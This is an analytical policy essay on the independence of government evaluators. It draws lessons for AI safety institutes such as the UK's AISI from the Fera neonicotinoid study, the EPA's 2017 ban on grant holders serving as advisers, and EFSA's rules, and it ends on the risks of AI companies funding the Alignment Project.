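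The report's summary nevertheless stated that "No clear consistent relationships were observed". Fera put the report online in March 2013 without publishing it in a peer-reviewed journal, and the environment secretary, Owen Paterson, relied on it to oppose a European moratorium on neonicotinoids. In June the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) criticised the study's contaminated control site and Fera's interpretation of the results. Buglife, which campaigns for insects and other invertebrates, reports in *Pesticide report was Defra’s dodgy dossier* that Defra still told a committee of MPs in September that the study had "found no relationship between colony growth and neonicotinoid residues". This was a stronger claim than the summary had made, and Fera's results table contained some strong links.

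#### Goulson's reanalysis

Dave Goulson, a biologist at the University of Sussex, analysed the same data with simpler assumptions. He ran the analysis once with undetected residues set to zero and once with them set to the detection limit. The table compares his results with Fera's. A *p* value below 0.05 is conventionally considered statistically significant.

| Pesticide and outcome | Fera: share of runs significant | Goulson: *p*, undetected = zero | Goulson: *p*, undetected = limit |
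|---|---|---|---|
| Clothianidin in nectar, queens | 100% | 0.023 | 0.048 |
| Clothianidin in nectar, weight | 0.3% | 0.002 | 0.070 |
| Thiamethoxam in pollen, queens | 74.8% (0% without two colonies) | 0.026 | 0.074 |
| Thiamethoxam in pollen, weight | 90% (36.3% without two colonies) | 0.027 | 0.011 |
| Thiamethoxam in nectar, queens | 0% | 0.195 | 0.348 |
| Thiamethoxam in nectar, weight | 36.5% | 0.067 | 0.077 |

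Fera used the colonies' final weight, while Goulson used their weight gain, so the weight rows aren't exactly comparable. Fera had also rerun the thiamethoxam pollen analysis without two colonies that had very high residues. Goulson objected that they weren't outliers by the usual statistical definition, and dropping them removed much of the evidence of harm.

Goulson found significant links under both assumptions between clothianidin and queens, and between thiamethoxam in pollen and weight. All 12 of his estimates pointed towards harm. He concluded that Fera had produced the first clear evidence of substantial damage to free-flying bees from normal farming.

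Access to the data let Goulson make a calculation that others could repeat, instead of arguing about wording. The Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to FERA study / Defra analysis of neonicotinoids* records that Lynn Dicks, a Cambridge ecologist, had asked for the raw data when Fera's report came out. Goulson archived the full dataset online, so anyone can check his work too. Fera also deserves some credit for publishing its awkward results table, because critics would otherwise have had only the summary.

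In response to the reanalysis, a Fera spokesman also clarified to The Guardian (*UK drew wrong conclusion from its neonicotinoids study, scientist says*, 2015) that the experiment had lacked the power to reach firm conclusions, and that a lack of evidence of harm didn't mean the chemicals were benign. This was a much weaker claim than the one Defra had made to MPs.

The size of the effect, and even its existence in these data, remain open to dispute. Dicks argued in 2013 that several statistical approaches would have detected a strong effect, and noted that even the least productive site averaged 16 queens a colony, more than the 13 in the Stirling study's untreated colonies. Goulson's results also depend on how one treats undetected residues. He tested six links, and if one corrects for this by dividing the usual 0.05 threshold by six, only one result remains significant when undetected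 residues are counted as zero, and none does under the other assumption. That correction is strict, but Goulson's phrase "inescapable conclusion" was still too strong. There were only three sites, and Fera hadn't assigned their colonies to particular doses, so bees that collected more pesticide may have differed in other ways.

Goulson wasn't neutral either, because he co-wrote the Stirling study that Fera had set out to check. Fera's lead author left within months of the report to work for Syngenta, which makes neonicotinoids. Neither fact shows who was right, and there is no public evidence that Defra changed Fera's summary.

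Later research supports Goulson on the direction of the effect. A larger experiment in Sweden, published in 2015, found that clothianidin seed coatings harmed wild bees. But *A restatement of recent advances in the natural science evidence base* (Godfray, Blacquière and colleagues, 2015) reviewed more than 80 new studies and concluded that major gaps remained. The EU banned outdoor use of all three chemicals in 2018.

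### Rights to publish

Research contracts for UK departments usually say that permission to publish "shall not be unreasonably withheld", according to Sedley's witnesses. Researchers must still ask for permission, and then argue about what is reasonable with the organisation that may award their next contract. A stronger clause would let researchers publish a fixed period after submitting the report, say 30 days. During that time, the funder could comment, prepare a reply and ask the researchers to remove specific dangerous details. Sedley accepted a month's notice as fair.

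Fixed release dates deal with delay more directly. British government statisticians announce in advance when they will release unemployment figures, so a minister can't quietly postpone bad ones. Research finishes late more often than monthly statistics do, but an agency could still set a release date at the start and publicly explain any change to it. If a decision can't wait, the agency can release early results with suitable warnings, as the Welsh government does.

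Fera's scientists worked for the government, so any who disagreed with the summary would have needed a scientific integrity policy rather than contract rights. Such policies typically bar officials from suppressing or altering findings for political reasons and protect scientists who speak up. Britain's principles for scientific advice let official advisers contradict government policy in public. In the US, agencies have their own policies, but the agency that broke the rules may also be the one that investigates. An executive order of May 2025 told agencies to revise their policies and put a senior appointee at each in charge of alleged violations. Such an appointee will be least independent when the complaint is about political interference.

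An agency can also publish dissent with the main report. The Ministry of Defence set up a board of scientists, veterans and campaigners to oversee a test for exposure to depleted uranium. The board found no detectable exposure, and the ministry published that conclusion with a minority review that questioned whether the test was valid. Readers of an AI evaluation would learn a lot from a similar dissent by any tester who disagreed with the summary.

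### Europe's rules on food studies

The EU went furthest in taking control of publication away from funders, although it targeted companies. Regulation 2019/1381, which has applied since March 2021, followed a public campaign over the weedkiller glyphosate. Critics had objected that EFSA relied on company studies that outsiders couldn't read.

A company that wants approval for a pesticide or food additive must now notify EFSA of each study it commissions to support the application, before the study begins. The laboratory must notify EFSA too. If the company later leaves out a notified study without a good reason, EFSA treats the application as invalid. The company can apply again with the missing study, but EFSA then waits six months before starting its assessment. EFSA would therefore have a record of the missing studies if a company ran ten trials and submitted only the best six.

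Once EFSA accepts an application as valid, it publishes the studies and invites comments, including on whether other relevant data exist. A company can ask EFSA to keep certain information secret, such as details of a manufacturing process, but only if it shows that disclosure could significantly harm it. EFSA can release even that information if it bears on a conclusion about foreseeable effects on health.

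These rules have less effect on research that a regulator itself runs or funds. They wouldn't have made a British minister describe the Fera study accurately. But advance notification would suit a state evaluator well, because it shows that results are missing even when the results are secret. AISI could file a short entry with the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog, each time it began an evaluation or funded a study. If it logged ten and published six, the auditors could ask about the other four.

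### What state AI evaluators release

AISI publishes research papers, the code for Inspect and some of its test results, but it reveals more about some models than others. In May 2024 it released results for five leading models with colours in place of their names, so readers couldn't tell which company had the weak safeguards. That November, AISI and its American counterpart published a joint report on a named model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. AISI also gives findings to developers privately, and some of these reach the public only through a company's own safety document, in which the company chooses how to describe them.

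In the US, CAISI has recently published more about Chinese models than about American ones, and the House bill would leave publication to the CAISI director's discretion. The NSA's classified testing under Executive Order 14409 will presumably reveal even less. The EU's AI Act requires the AI Office to protect any trade secrets it obtains from developers.

The AI Security Institute's (AISI's) published guidance on grants doesn't say whether AISI or other funders can stop or delay a paper. AISI expects Challenge Fund winners to report against performance measures, under terms set out in a funding agreement. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* asks applicants to the £15 million fund how they will spread their findings, which suggests that AISI wants them to publish, but it doesn't say who owns the data. Winners receive the funding agreement at the end of the competition and have two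 weeks to sign it. Few will want to dispute the publication terms at that point.

AISI also has some power over its grant holders that no publication clause would remove. It pays them in arrears, and the Alignment Project team reviews each final report to check that the researchers delivered what they had agreed. These are ordinary safeguards for public money, and nothing suggests that AISI has used them to influence a finding. But a small non-profit that is waiting for a payment to cover last month's salaries is in a poor position to insist on a sentence AISI dislikes. AISI could settle much of the uncertainty by publishing its standard agreement, with a clause stating that payment never depends on what a study finds.

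### The case for secrecy

An evaluator has good reasons to withhold some information. The full records of a biological uplift study would show where novices got stuck and which advice helped them continue, which is what an attacker would want to know. Companies also give evaluators unreleased models and details of their safeguards, and would share less if they expected the details to be published. And if an evaluator publishes its test questions, they can end up in the next model's training data, and that model may then score well because it has memorized the answers.

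But each of these reasons covers only part of an evaluation. Dangerous laboratory details may have to stay secret permanently, but a company's interest in hiding an unreleased model mostly ends when it releases the model. The risk of spoiling a test justifies hiding the questions, but not the score. None of these reasons justifies hiding the fact that a test took place, how many people took part or how sure the testers were. If an evaluator applies one label, such as "sensitive", to all of this information, outsiders can't tell whether it is withholding something because of a biosecurity risk or because it would be embarrassing.

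Governments can also publish more about dangerous subjects than officials may first think. Sedley describes British research on how prepared organisations were for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear terrorism. Some people feared that even the questions would reveal weaknesses. Researchers and civil servants met to discuss the questions, the methods and how to present the results, and the research came out promptly and in full.

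Cleared outside reviewers could check material that must stay secret. Britain's tax authority already lets approved researchers analyse confidential tax records in its Data Lab and publish the results. In the US, an independent team reanalysed the Six Cities study of air pollution without making its participants' health records public. Reviewers of an AI evaluation would need the full results, including tests that the evaluator left out of its report, and the drafts from before and after the developer commented. They could redo the main calculations and compare them with the summary, a check that would have been enough to expose the problem at Fera.

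An evaluator that picks its own reviewers will tend to clear people it finds congenial, and those people will want to keep their clearances. Fera, for example, would have been least likely to choose Goulson, because he had helped write the paper it was testing, yet he was the one interested enough in the answer to spend time on the data. A body such as the Royal Society could choose the panel instead and include at least one scientist who has publicly criticised the evaluator.

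The reviewers would also need a right to publish. They could write a page on whether the public report fairly reflected the secret results, and the evaluator could remove specific dangerous details from that page but not the reviewers' conclusion. If the reviewers could report only to the evaluator, their advice might be useful, but the public would be no better able to judge the evaluator's findings.

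## Grant holders who advise or review for the agency

Outside reviewers can check an evaluator only if they are free to criticise it, but many of the best qualified hold its grants or hope to. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has the same difficulty with its scientific advisers. In 2017 it banned its grant holders from advising it. The courts struck the ban down in 2020, but their rulings did not fully settle the issue.

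### The EPA ban

EPA had 22 advisory committees at the time. The Science Advisory Board covers all of the agency's work, while the seven-member Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee reviews the evidence behind national limits on air pollution. EPA doesn't have to follow their advice, but it must explain any important difference between a proposed air standard and the clean air committee's recommendation.

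For years EPA let its grant holders serve on its advisory committees. *Natural Resources Defense Council v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency* (2020), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, describes the safeguards. Candidates disclosed their finances, and ethics officials reviewed members' activities for conflicts. Members recused themselves from particular decisions in which they still had an interest. If a committee discussed a member's own research, that member took no part, and the public minutes recorded the recusal.

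Government-wide ethics rules made much the same distinction. In *Physicians for Social Responsibility v. Wheeler* (2020), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit quoted two examples from them. A chemist whose employer is developing an AIDS vaccine may advise on standards for all AIDS vaccine trials, because the standards affect the employer only as one company among many. But a university employee may not advise on an evaluation of that university's performance.

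On 31 October 2017, Scott Pruitt, who then ran EPA, added a blanket ban on advisory committee members who held an EPA grant or would benefit substantially from one. It exempted state, tribal and local government agencies with EPA grants. Citing independence, Pruitt wrote in a memorandum that spent about half a page on the subject that a grant could create "the appearance or reality of potential interference" with a member's objectivity.

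EPA's *Administrator Pruitt Issues Directive to Ensure Independence, Geographic Diversity & Integrity* (2017) reported that members of three committees had received upwards of $77 million in direct EPA grants over three years while serving. *EPA Administrator Pruitt Cleans Up Advisory Committees*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, made a better argument for the ban. It pointed out that EPA asked the clean air committee to review science that EPA had probably funded. This is an indirect form of self-review, because the reviewers didn't necessarily do the research but the same agency paid for their work.

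Little of the $77 million would have reached the members personally, because research grants mostly pay for staff, equipment and university overheads. The members still had a stake, since academic careers depend on grants. But the total doesn't show how often a member advised on something connected with a grant, or whether recusal failed in those cases.

The ban forced some members to choose between their grants and their advisory roles. Peter Adams, a chemical engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, kept his grant, and EPA ended his service on a panel reviewing particle pollution. Elizabeth Anne Sheppard, a biostatistician at the University of Washington, gave up her role in a $3 million study of air pollution and health to stay on the clean air committee.

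#### Scientists paid by industry

The ban did not apply to scientists employed or funded by regulated companies. The Emmett Environmental Law & Policy Clinic at Harvard, which filed briefs against the ban on behalf of former officials, argued that Pruitt had given no reason why EPA grants should disqualify a scientist when industry money did not. The exemption for state agencies was also hard to justify, because if an EPA grant compromises a professor, it could presumably compromise a state official whose agency relies on EPA money.

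Federal law requires the membership of these committees to be "fairly balanced", and removing many of the academics makes that harder. This weakens one argument a defender of the ban could make, that everyone knows which way an oil company's scientist may lean and that committees are supposed to include a range of views.

The clinic cites an analysis by the Union of Concerned Scientists, a science advocacy group that was itself suing EPA. The analysis found that the share of university scientists on the Science Advisory Board fell from 79 to 47 per cent between 2017 and 2019. The share of industry scientists rose from 6 to 22 per cent, and that of consultants, most of them with industry ties, rose from 2 to 18 per cent.

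The ban was only one cause of this shift. *EPA gives up on barring grantees from science advisory panels* (Reilly, 2020) reported that Pruitt had also ended the custom of reappointing members for a second term. He had applied the ban to only three of the 22 committees. If a grant did destroy a scientist's independence, the other 19 committees needed the ban too.

### The three rulings of 2020

Three groups of plaintiffs sued in different courts. All of them won something, but the courts decided different questions.

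In New York, Judge Denise Cote ruled on 10 February that the ban was "arbitrary and capricious", the legal term for a decision that an agency hasn't properly reasoned through. EPA could change its policy, but it had to explain why disclosure and recusal were no longer enough, and it hadn't. It had also ignored how the ban would affect the committees' balance and the scientists who had planned their research around the old rules. Cote rejected the plaintiffs' claim that EPA should have asked for public comments first. On 15 April she struck down the ban, refusing to leave it in place while EPA looked for a better justification.

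The First Circuit's decision in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. Wheeler* (23 March 2020) went less far. EPA had argued that courts could not review its choice of advisers. The judges disagreed, and gave the example of a policy they could review, in which an agency allowed only people paid by a regulated business to serve. They sent the case back to the lower court without deciding whether the ban on grant holders was lawful.

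The D.C. Circuit ruled on 21 April. It agreed with Cote that EPA had failed to explain itself, and noted that neither the directive nor the memorandum mentioned the earlier policy. EPA had also never considered that people good enough to win its grants might be among the best qualified to advise it, even though several statutes require it to use the best available science. The court held as well that EPA should have submitted the ban to the Office of Government Ethics, which writes the federal rules on conflicts of interest. (Cote had found that private plaintiffs couldn't enforce that requirement.)

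The courts ruled on EPA's reasoning, and none held that a grant can never create a conflict of interest. The D.C. Circuit wrote that "nothing prevents EPA from developing an appointment policy" that excludes people it used to accept, provided it explains why, so a later administration could try again with a fuller explanation. The Emmett clinic called the rulings "an unequivocal rejection" of an effort to reduce the role of independent science, which is fair only as a description of who won.

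EPA did not appeal Cote's decision. According to Reilly, the agency said in June 2020 that it would revive the ban only through a formal ethics regulation approved by the Office of Government Ethics.

### The missing evidence of bias

EPA gave Judge Cote no example of a grant holder who had offered biased advice. It submitted letters in which members of Congress and interest groups mostly complained that the committees lacked new members and people from certain regions. There was also no evidence that EPA had calculated what share of committee members held its grants.

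This was a serious failing in a policy that removed people from office, but it doesn't prove that the grant holders were unbiased. Nobody in the litigation seems to have looked for bias in a way that would find it. A researcher could compare how often grant holders and other academics on the same panels sided with EPA's staff. The studies of central banks aren't a substitute, because they covered the banks' own economists, who depend on their employer much more than a professor depends on one grant.

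Recusal may also have worked less well in practice than the written procedures suggest. In 2013 EPA's inspector general, an internal watchdog, examined the clean air committee and one other. According to the First Circuit's summary of the report, the procedures for handling conflicts were adequate, but staff had not always clearly followed them. The inspector general recommended better records. An agency that relies on recusal needs them because otherwise nobody can tell whether a member had no conflict or had one that went unnoticed.

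The committees' later decisions don't settle the matter either. In 2019, when few academics remained on the clean air committee, most of its members disagreed with EPA's career staff and advised leaving the limits on fine particles unchanged. That advice could be a sign of independence if grant holders had previously been approving the staff's work uncritically. It could also be a sign of industry influence, since the chair had consulted for the American Petroleum Institute. Some members admitted that the committee lacked the full range of expertise it needed, which is a problem under either interpretation.

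### New administrations, new committees

Ending the ban did little to protect advisers, because the head of EPA could still decide whom to appoint. In March 2021 the Biden administration dismissed the whole Science Advisory Board. Frazin reported in *EPA Announces New Members Of Science Board After Firing Trump Appointees* that only six of the 47 members named that August had been on the old board.

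The second Trump administration did the same in January 2025. EPA said it was resetting the board and the clean air committee to reverse their "politicization" under President Biden. The clean air committee then had no members for more than a year.

EPA's *Administrator Zeldin Announces Selection of Members* (2026) named a new clean air committee on 9 March 2026. Its chair, the consultant Tony Cox, also chaired the committee during Trump's first term. The other six members include two state officials, a retina specialist, and employees of a steel company and a carbon black maker. Reilly and Guillén (2026), in *Zeldin skips over academics for influential EPA advisory panel*, reported that the committee has no academic researchers, although many were nominated. EPA therefore did not need a ban to form a committee without university grant holders.

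The new Science Advisory Board, announced on 17 April, has 37 members, of whom 21 come from academia and five from industry, according to Bloomberg Tax's *EPA Chief Zeldin Names New Members of Science Advisory Board* (2026). Academics therefore make up about 57 per cent of the board, more than in 2019 but well below the 79 per cent of 2017, if the two counts used similar categories. EPA's *Administrator Zeldin Announces Selection of Members to the Science Advisory Board* (2026) lists each member's employer but not whether they hold an EPA grant, so it doesn't show how many of the academics do.

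Advisers don't always side with the officials who appoint them. During Trump's first term, the Science Advisory Board challenged several of the EPA's plans to loosen regulations, even though the administration had appointed or reappointed many of the board's members. The EPA's head, Andrew Wheeler, responded by giving the chair alone the power to decide which proposed rules the board would review.

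Repeated purges may also make the committees less useful to EPA. In Mondaq's *EPA Again Reconstitutes the SAB and CASAC*, a legal commentator who had previously called agreement with the clean air committee "a necessary and sufficient condition to surviving judicial review" asks whether judges will keep deferring to committees that each administration replaces.

A rule about grants can't make an AI evaluator's advisers independent if a minister can dismiss them all. Fixed terms, published reasons for any dismissal and an outside body that nominates candidates would protect them better. EPA, for example, must choose the members of its pesticide panel from 12 scientists that NIH and the National Science Foundation have nominated.

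### Where other rules draw the line

Before Pruitt's ban, federal policy on reviewers took into account the kind of funding a scientist received and what the agency wanted reviewed. The White House Office of Management and Budget's *Final Information Quality Bulletin for Peer Review* (2005), first issued in December 2004, sets minimum standards for reviewing important government science. An earlier draft would have excluded scientists funded by the agency. The university association COGR described that as one of the draft's most contentious points, and the final version dropped it.

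According to the bulletin, there should generally be no question about whether a scientist with an investigator-initiated grant can give the agency independent advice "on other projects". The scientist chose the hypothesis or method and outside experts judged the proposal, so the agency had little chance to steer the research. The bulletin contrasts these grants with consulting and contract work. It adds that scientists are less independent when they design or carry out a study with the agency, and that some people may doubt the independence of a reviewer whom the same agency uses repeatedly. It therefore tells agencies to rotate reviewers where they can.

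The reasoning is sound for research the agency has already funded, but it hardly applies to a scientist who needs the next grant. Peer review of proposals helps here too, because an annoyed official can't easily overrule a panel of outside experts, but it helps less when the agency makes the final choice.

Many AI grants don't clearly fit either of the bulletin's categories. Researchers proposed their own projects to AISI's Challenge Fund, but AISI's Research Sponsors helped shape them, which is closer to the joint work that the bulletin warns about. The Systemic Safety Grants, which had outside reviewers, are more like the kind of grant it accepts. If AISI only asked reviewers whether they held one of its grants, it would miss this difference.

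#### The National Academies

The bulletin tells agencies choosing reviewers from outside government to adopt or adapt the conflict of interest policy of the US National Academies, which produce scientific reports for the government. Under that policy, a conflict is any interest that could impair a person's objectivity or give a person or organisation an unfair competitive advantage. The part about competitive advantage matters in small fields, where a reviewer may be judging a competitor.

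The Academies' 2003 policy, the version the bulletin cites, also covers self-review. Scientists may sit on a committee that discusses their published work, but not on one whose main purpose is to evaluate it. They can still provide information to that committee. When the Academies can't get the necessary expertise any other way, they accept some conflicts and disclose them publicly.

The policy treats strong opinions differently from financial interests. The Academies recruit some reviewers for their strong views, to test a draft report. An AI evaluator could do the same by inviting a reviewer who thinks its whole approach is mistaken, as long as that person isn't the only reviewer.

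#### Europe's food regulator

EFSA is mainly concerned with private money. Its current rules bar experts who work for the food industry, campaign groups or other non-governmental organisations, or who have investments in affected businesses. Many other interests trigger a two-year cooling-off period. Companies may fund an expert's research, but private money should not exceed 25 per cent of the expert's research budget in areas related to EFSA's work (EFSA 2024). There is no matching cap on public money. EFSA's *Decision on Competing Interest Management* (2025) contains the detailed procedures.

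A percentage cap, oddly, lets laboratories with more public money accept more from companies. If company money is capped at 25 per cent of the total, a laboratory with €100,000 of public money can accept about €33,000 from companies, and one with €1 million can accept about €333,000. This makes some sense, since the richer laboratory could more easily survive without its sponsors, but €333,000 is still a lot of money to lose.

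Corporate Europe Observatory's *New EFSA independence policy likely rejects most Parliament demands* (2017) objected that the ceiling was so high it would exclude hardly anyone. The group, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, also warned that EFSA might apply the limit to each company separately. An expert could then take 20 per cent of a budget from each of four companies, 80 per cent in all, and still qualify. EFSA's 2024 wording refers to funding from "the private sector", which suggests that EFSA now adds the companies' money together.

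EFSA's approach makes sense for its usual work, in which experts assess a company's product, because public research councils don't sell pesticides. It fits a review of an AI company's model for the same reason. It fits much less well when experts review a state evaluator's own benchmark, because the conflict of interest then comes from the evaluator's grants. Pruitt's ban had the opposite defect, since it excluded people funded by EPA but allowed people funded by the companies EPA regulates.

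An evaluator that used one rule for all its advisers would get some cases wrong. It should first identify whose work is under review, then look for reviewers who don't depend on whoever produced it.

### Three reviewers for an AI test

The table shows how three of these rules would apply to people a state evaluator might ask for advice. The simplifying assumptions are that Pruitt's ban covered the evaluator's grants and that none of the three people has money from an AI company.

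| Reviewer | Pruitt's ban | White House bulletin | EFSA's 25 per cent cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant holder judging a rival team's method | Excludes | Generally allows as regards the grant, but rivalry may be a conflict | Allows |
| Contractor judging results from a test it built | Allows, because it names only grants | Excludes | Allows |
| Adviser waiting for a grant decision | Probably allows, because the adviser has no grant yet | Doesn't settle the question | Allows |

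Suppose AISI has funded a university team to build a cyberattack benchmark, then asks the team's leader to review a different benchmark from a second team. The main problem is the reviewer's stake in their own benchmark, not the grant itself. If the reviewer rejects the rival's work, AISI will probably keep using the reviewer's, which brings the reviewer citations, influence and perhaps more money. This is the unfair competitive advantage that the National Academies' policy describes.

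The federal ethics rule about the vaccine chemist leads to the same result. The chemist could advise because the standards affected the chemist's employer only as part of a large class. But when only two benchmarks compete, a decision about one directly and obviously affects the other.

AISI should not ignore the rival, though, who has a strong motive to find real faults and the skill to find them. It could ask the rival for written criticism, let the second team answer, and have people from neither team judge. It could also run both benchmarks on models with known abilities, so that it relies less on the reviewers' opinions.

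A firm might build an evaluation to AISI's specification, and a new model might then score surprisingly low when AISI runs the test. If AISI asked the firm to review the report, the bulletin would rule this out because reviewers must not have helped produce the work, and because its standards are stricter for contractors than for holders of competitive grants. Pruitt's ban would not have excluded the contractor, which is strange given that his memorandum urged advisers to avoid "financial entanglements" with EPA.

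The firm that built the test should still answer questions about it, because it may know, for example, that the test breaks when a model takes more than an hour over a task. But it shouldn't decide whether the result is valid. Cases are harder when a reviewer built only part of a test. Someone who wrote the scoring rule can fairly review how testers set up the model, but not a dispute over whether the rule marked a correct answer wrong. If AISI recorded who had built each component, it could exclude reviewers from questions about their own components and use them on the rest.

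**An adviser has a grant application pending.** Suppose an adviser has applied for £200,000 and has a 30 per cent chance of getting it. If the adviser thinks that a harsh review of AISI's benchmark would cut that chance to 20 per cent, the expected cost of writing one is

(0.30 − 0.20) × £200,000 = £20,000.

An adviser who already holds a secure grant has less to lose right away by criticizing the agency than one still seeking a grant of the same size. Pruitt's ban therefore seems to have kept out the advisers who had less reason to fear the agency. An adviser who believes AISI might retaliate has a reason to hold back criticism, even if they misjudge the odds.

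An evaluator can't exclude everyone who might one day apply for a grant, because that could be most of the field, but it can ask advisers whether they have applications pending. AISI aimed to decide on full Challenge Fund proposals within weeks, so an evaluator could often wait for the decision before asking the applicant for a review. If the review can't wait, a research council could decide that one application instead. Either would be better than relying on disclosure, which informs readers of the adviser's interest but doesn't remove it.

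### The EU's scientific panel

The EU has written independence rules for AI advisers into law. Article 68 of the AI Act creates a scientific panel of independent experts to help the AI Office enforce the rules on general-purpose models. The panel can warn the Office about dangerous models, advise it on which ones pose systemic risks, and help develop evaluation methods, including benchmarks. The Commission selects the members, and its implementing rules of March 2025 allow up to 60, with renewable 24-month terms.

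Members must be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. They may not seek or take instructions from anyone in carrying out their tasks, and each must publicly declare their interests. The AI Office must set up procedures to prevent and manage conflicts of interest.

Like EFSA's cap, these conditions target companies. The Act doesn't say that a research grant or contract from the Commission disqualifies an expert. Such a rule would exclude many European academics, since the EU is a major funder of their research. The ban on taking instructions gives members some protection against pressure from the Commission, but it doesn't cover a member who softens a criticism in the hope of another contract.

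Self-review is a more immediate problem for the panel. Article 92 lets the Commission appoint panel members as outside experts to evaluate a model. A member could therefore help design a benchmark, use it to test a company's model, and then advise the Office on whether the result was reliable. If the Office fined the company, the company's lawyers would raise this conflict of interest.

The AI Office could prevent this through its conflict procedures. It could require each declaration to list Commission grants, contracts and pending applications, along with any evaluation method the member helped build. It could also bar members from judging results that depend on their own methods, and publish each recusal, as EPA's committees did in their minutes. An outside body would be better placed to decide disputed cases, because some will involve funding the Office provided or work it commissioned.

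## Research money from the companies being evaluated

Independence rules for advisers usually cover experts who take company money, but AISI's largest grant programme, the Alignment Project, also takes it. The programme funds research on alignment, which means making AI systems do what people intend. Its backers include OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models AISI tests. They also include Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, and Amazon Web Services (AWS), whose parent company, Amazon, is a major investor in Anthropic.

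A fair argument for taking the companies' money is that they create the risks and profit from the technology, so taxpayers shouldn't have to pay for all the research. But a donor can influence the choice of projects, the evaluator's attitude toward the donor, and researchers who hope for company money or access later. A rule that prevents one of these kinds of influence may not prevent the others.

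### The Alignment Project

AISI launched the fund on 30 July 2025 with over £15 million. The UK government's announcement, *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, lists Anthropic and AWS among the backers, along with Canada's institute, public research funders and philanthropic organisations. AWS offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits, and the government invited other companies to contribute grants, computing or investment.

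OpenAI and Microsoft joined the fund in February 2026, which helped bring its total to £27 million. OpenAI gave $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), roughly a fifth of the total and almost half of the £12 million in new money.

The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60. In one funded project, economists at Yale and MIT will study how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control. In another, Stanford researchers will test a training method whose results should be easier to predict.

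AISI's Research Sponsors judged the expressions of interest. As in the Challenge Fund, they also helped each shortlisted team write a full proposal, this time for up to four weeks. According to AISI's application guidance, a panel independent of the assigned sponsors assessed the proposals, and each funder in the coalition could also review and score applications "according to their own criteria". The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) adds that a Selection Board Panel made the final decisions. It explains that AISI kept sponsors off the assessment panel to avoid "advocacy bias", since people who have spent weeks improving a proposal tend to want it to win.

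OpenAI states in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its grant doesn't create a new selection process or influence the existing one. It says the money lets the fund support more "already-vetted, high-quality projects."

The timing makes this believable. Full applications were due in October 2025 and AISI planned to decide by mid-November, while OpenAI announced its grant the following February. If the panel had already ranked the proposals, OpenAI's money may only have let AISI fund more of them. But the statement covers only OpenAI. Anthropic and AWS were backers from the start, when the guidance allowed every funder to score applications.

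AISI may have had an innocent reason for letting coalition members score research. Venture capital investors in the coalition want equity in the companies they back, so they can't judge a start-up by the criteria they would use for a university mathematician. A foreign government may want to fund its own researchers. AISI could have allowed for both without letting AI companies score research about their industry.

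#### What the documents leave open

AISI's documents don't say who sat on the assessment panel or the Selection Board. The phrase "independent of assigned Research Sponsors" excludes the person who helped with a particular proposal, but not other AISI staff or a donor's employees. The documents also don't say whether any company used its right to score, how much its scores counted, or whether a donor could choose which approved projects it funded. AISI promised to "consider" conflicts of interest during assessment, but didn't say what would disqualify a reviewer.

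The advisory board raises a similar question about independence. Its members "will guide the direction and research focus" of the project, according to the AI Security Institute's website. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* identifies one of them, Zico Kolter, as a member of OpenAI's board. The UK government's press releases, including *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, which announced OpenAI's gift, describe him only as a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. Another adviser, Sydney Levine, works at Google DeepMind. A third, Yoshua Bengio, founded LawZero, a non-profit that won one of the 60 grants.

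None of this means that an adviser helped a particular applicant. Advisers who set broad priorities may never see an application, and it would be hard to assemble a good alignment board without anyone with ties to a company or a likely grantee. But AISI could have listed those ties next to the advisers' names and said who left the room when the board or panel discussed those companies or grantees.

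The terms for publication also depend on who pays. When asked whether researchers would need approval to publish, the AI Security Institute said it would decide any restrictions case by case, "depending on the funding source and project type". It also said applicants should clarify a funder's requirements before releasing results. Investors in a start-up might reasonably want to restrict publication to protect a trade secret, but the Institute's answer doesn't rule out giving an AI company a similar right over a university study it funds. The funding agreement is also "typically not negotiable".

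Researchers own what they invent, but the Alignment Project gets a free worldwide licence to use it and can pass that licence on to others. The project doesn't say whether those others can include donors. If they can, a company that donates would partly be buying research it can use, which is harmless enough but should be public.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) may not answer these questions soon, because it may not run the scheme again in the same form. In February 2026 the government said a second round would open in the summer. AISI's *The Alignment Project* later called a similar programme in 2026 "unlikely", without giving a reason, though AISI expects to run other academic grant schemes.

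### Influence over which projects win

A donor doesn't need to get a weak project funded to change what a research programme finds. It can choose among good ones.

Suppose 100 equally good proposals pass expert review, and 20 of them might show that the leading companies' safety methods don't work. The fund can afford 60. If it picks the 60 at random, about 12 of them, or 20 per cent, will come from that group of 20.

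Now suppose a company pays for 12 of the 60 projects and picks none of the awkward ones. The fund draws the other 48 at random, so about 48 × 0.2 = 9.6 of those are awkward, or 16 per cent of all 60. If companies paid for half of the projects and chose in the same way, the share would fall to 10 per cent.

OpenAI's share of the Alignment Project's money is close to the one-fifth in this example, so its effect would have been modest even if it had chosen which proposals to fund. The damage would grow if companies paid for more of the fund or had a say over its priorities, because the awkward proposals might then never be among the 100.

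AI companies' interests also differ from those of a drug company that pays for a trial of its own product. Such trials favour the sponsor's product more often than trials funded by others, but alignment research mostly looks for ways to make future systems safer, and a company has good reasons to want methods that work. OpenAI even argues for funding research that would matter if today's dominant methods fail. A company is less likely to want evidence that nobody can make the next generation of models safe in time, or that a rival approach to building AI would be safer. Its scores would deserve the most suspicion on these topics.

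This is the easiest of the three routes to close. AISI could put all company money into one pool, give donors no scores and no choice of projects, and publish the names of the people who decide which projects to fund.

### Goodwill towards a donor

Even if OpenAI had no contact with the selection panel, AISI would know that OpenAI had paid for about a fifth of the fund. AISI's testers might then be a little slower to publish a damaging result about an OpenAI model, or a little more willing to accept the company's explanation for it.

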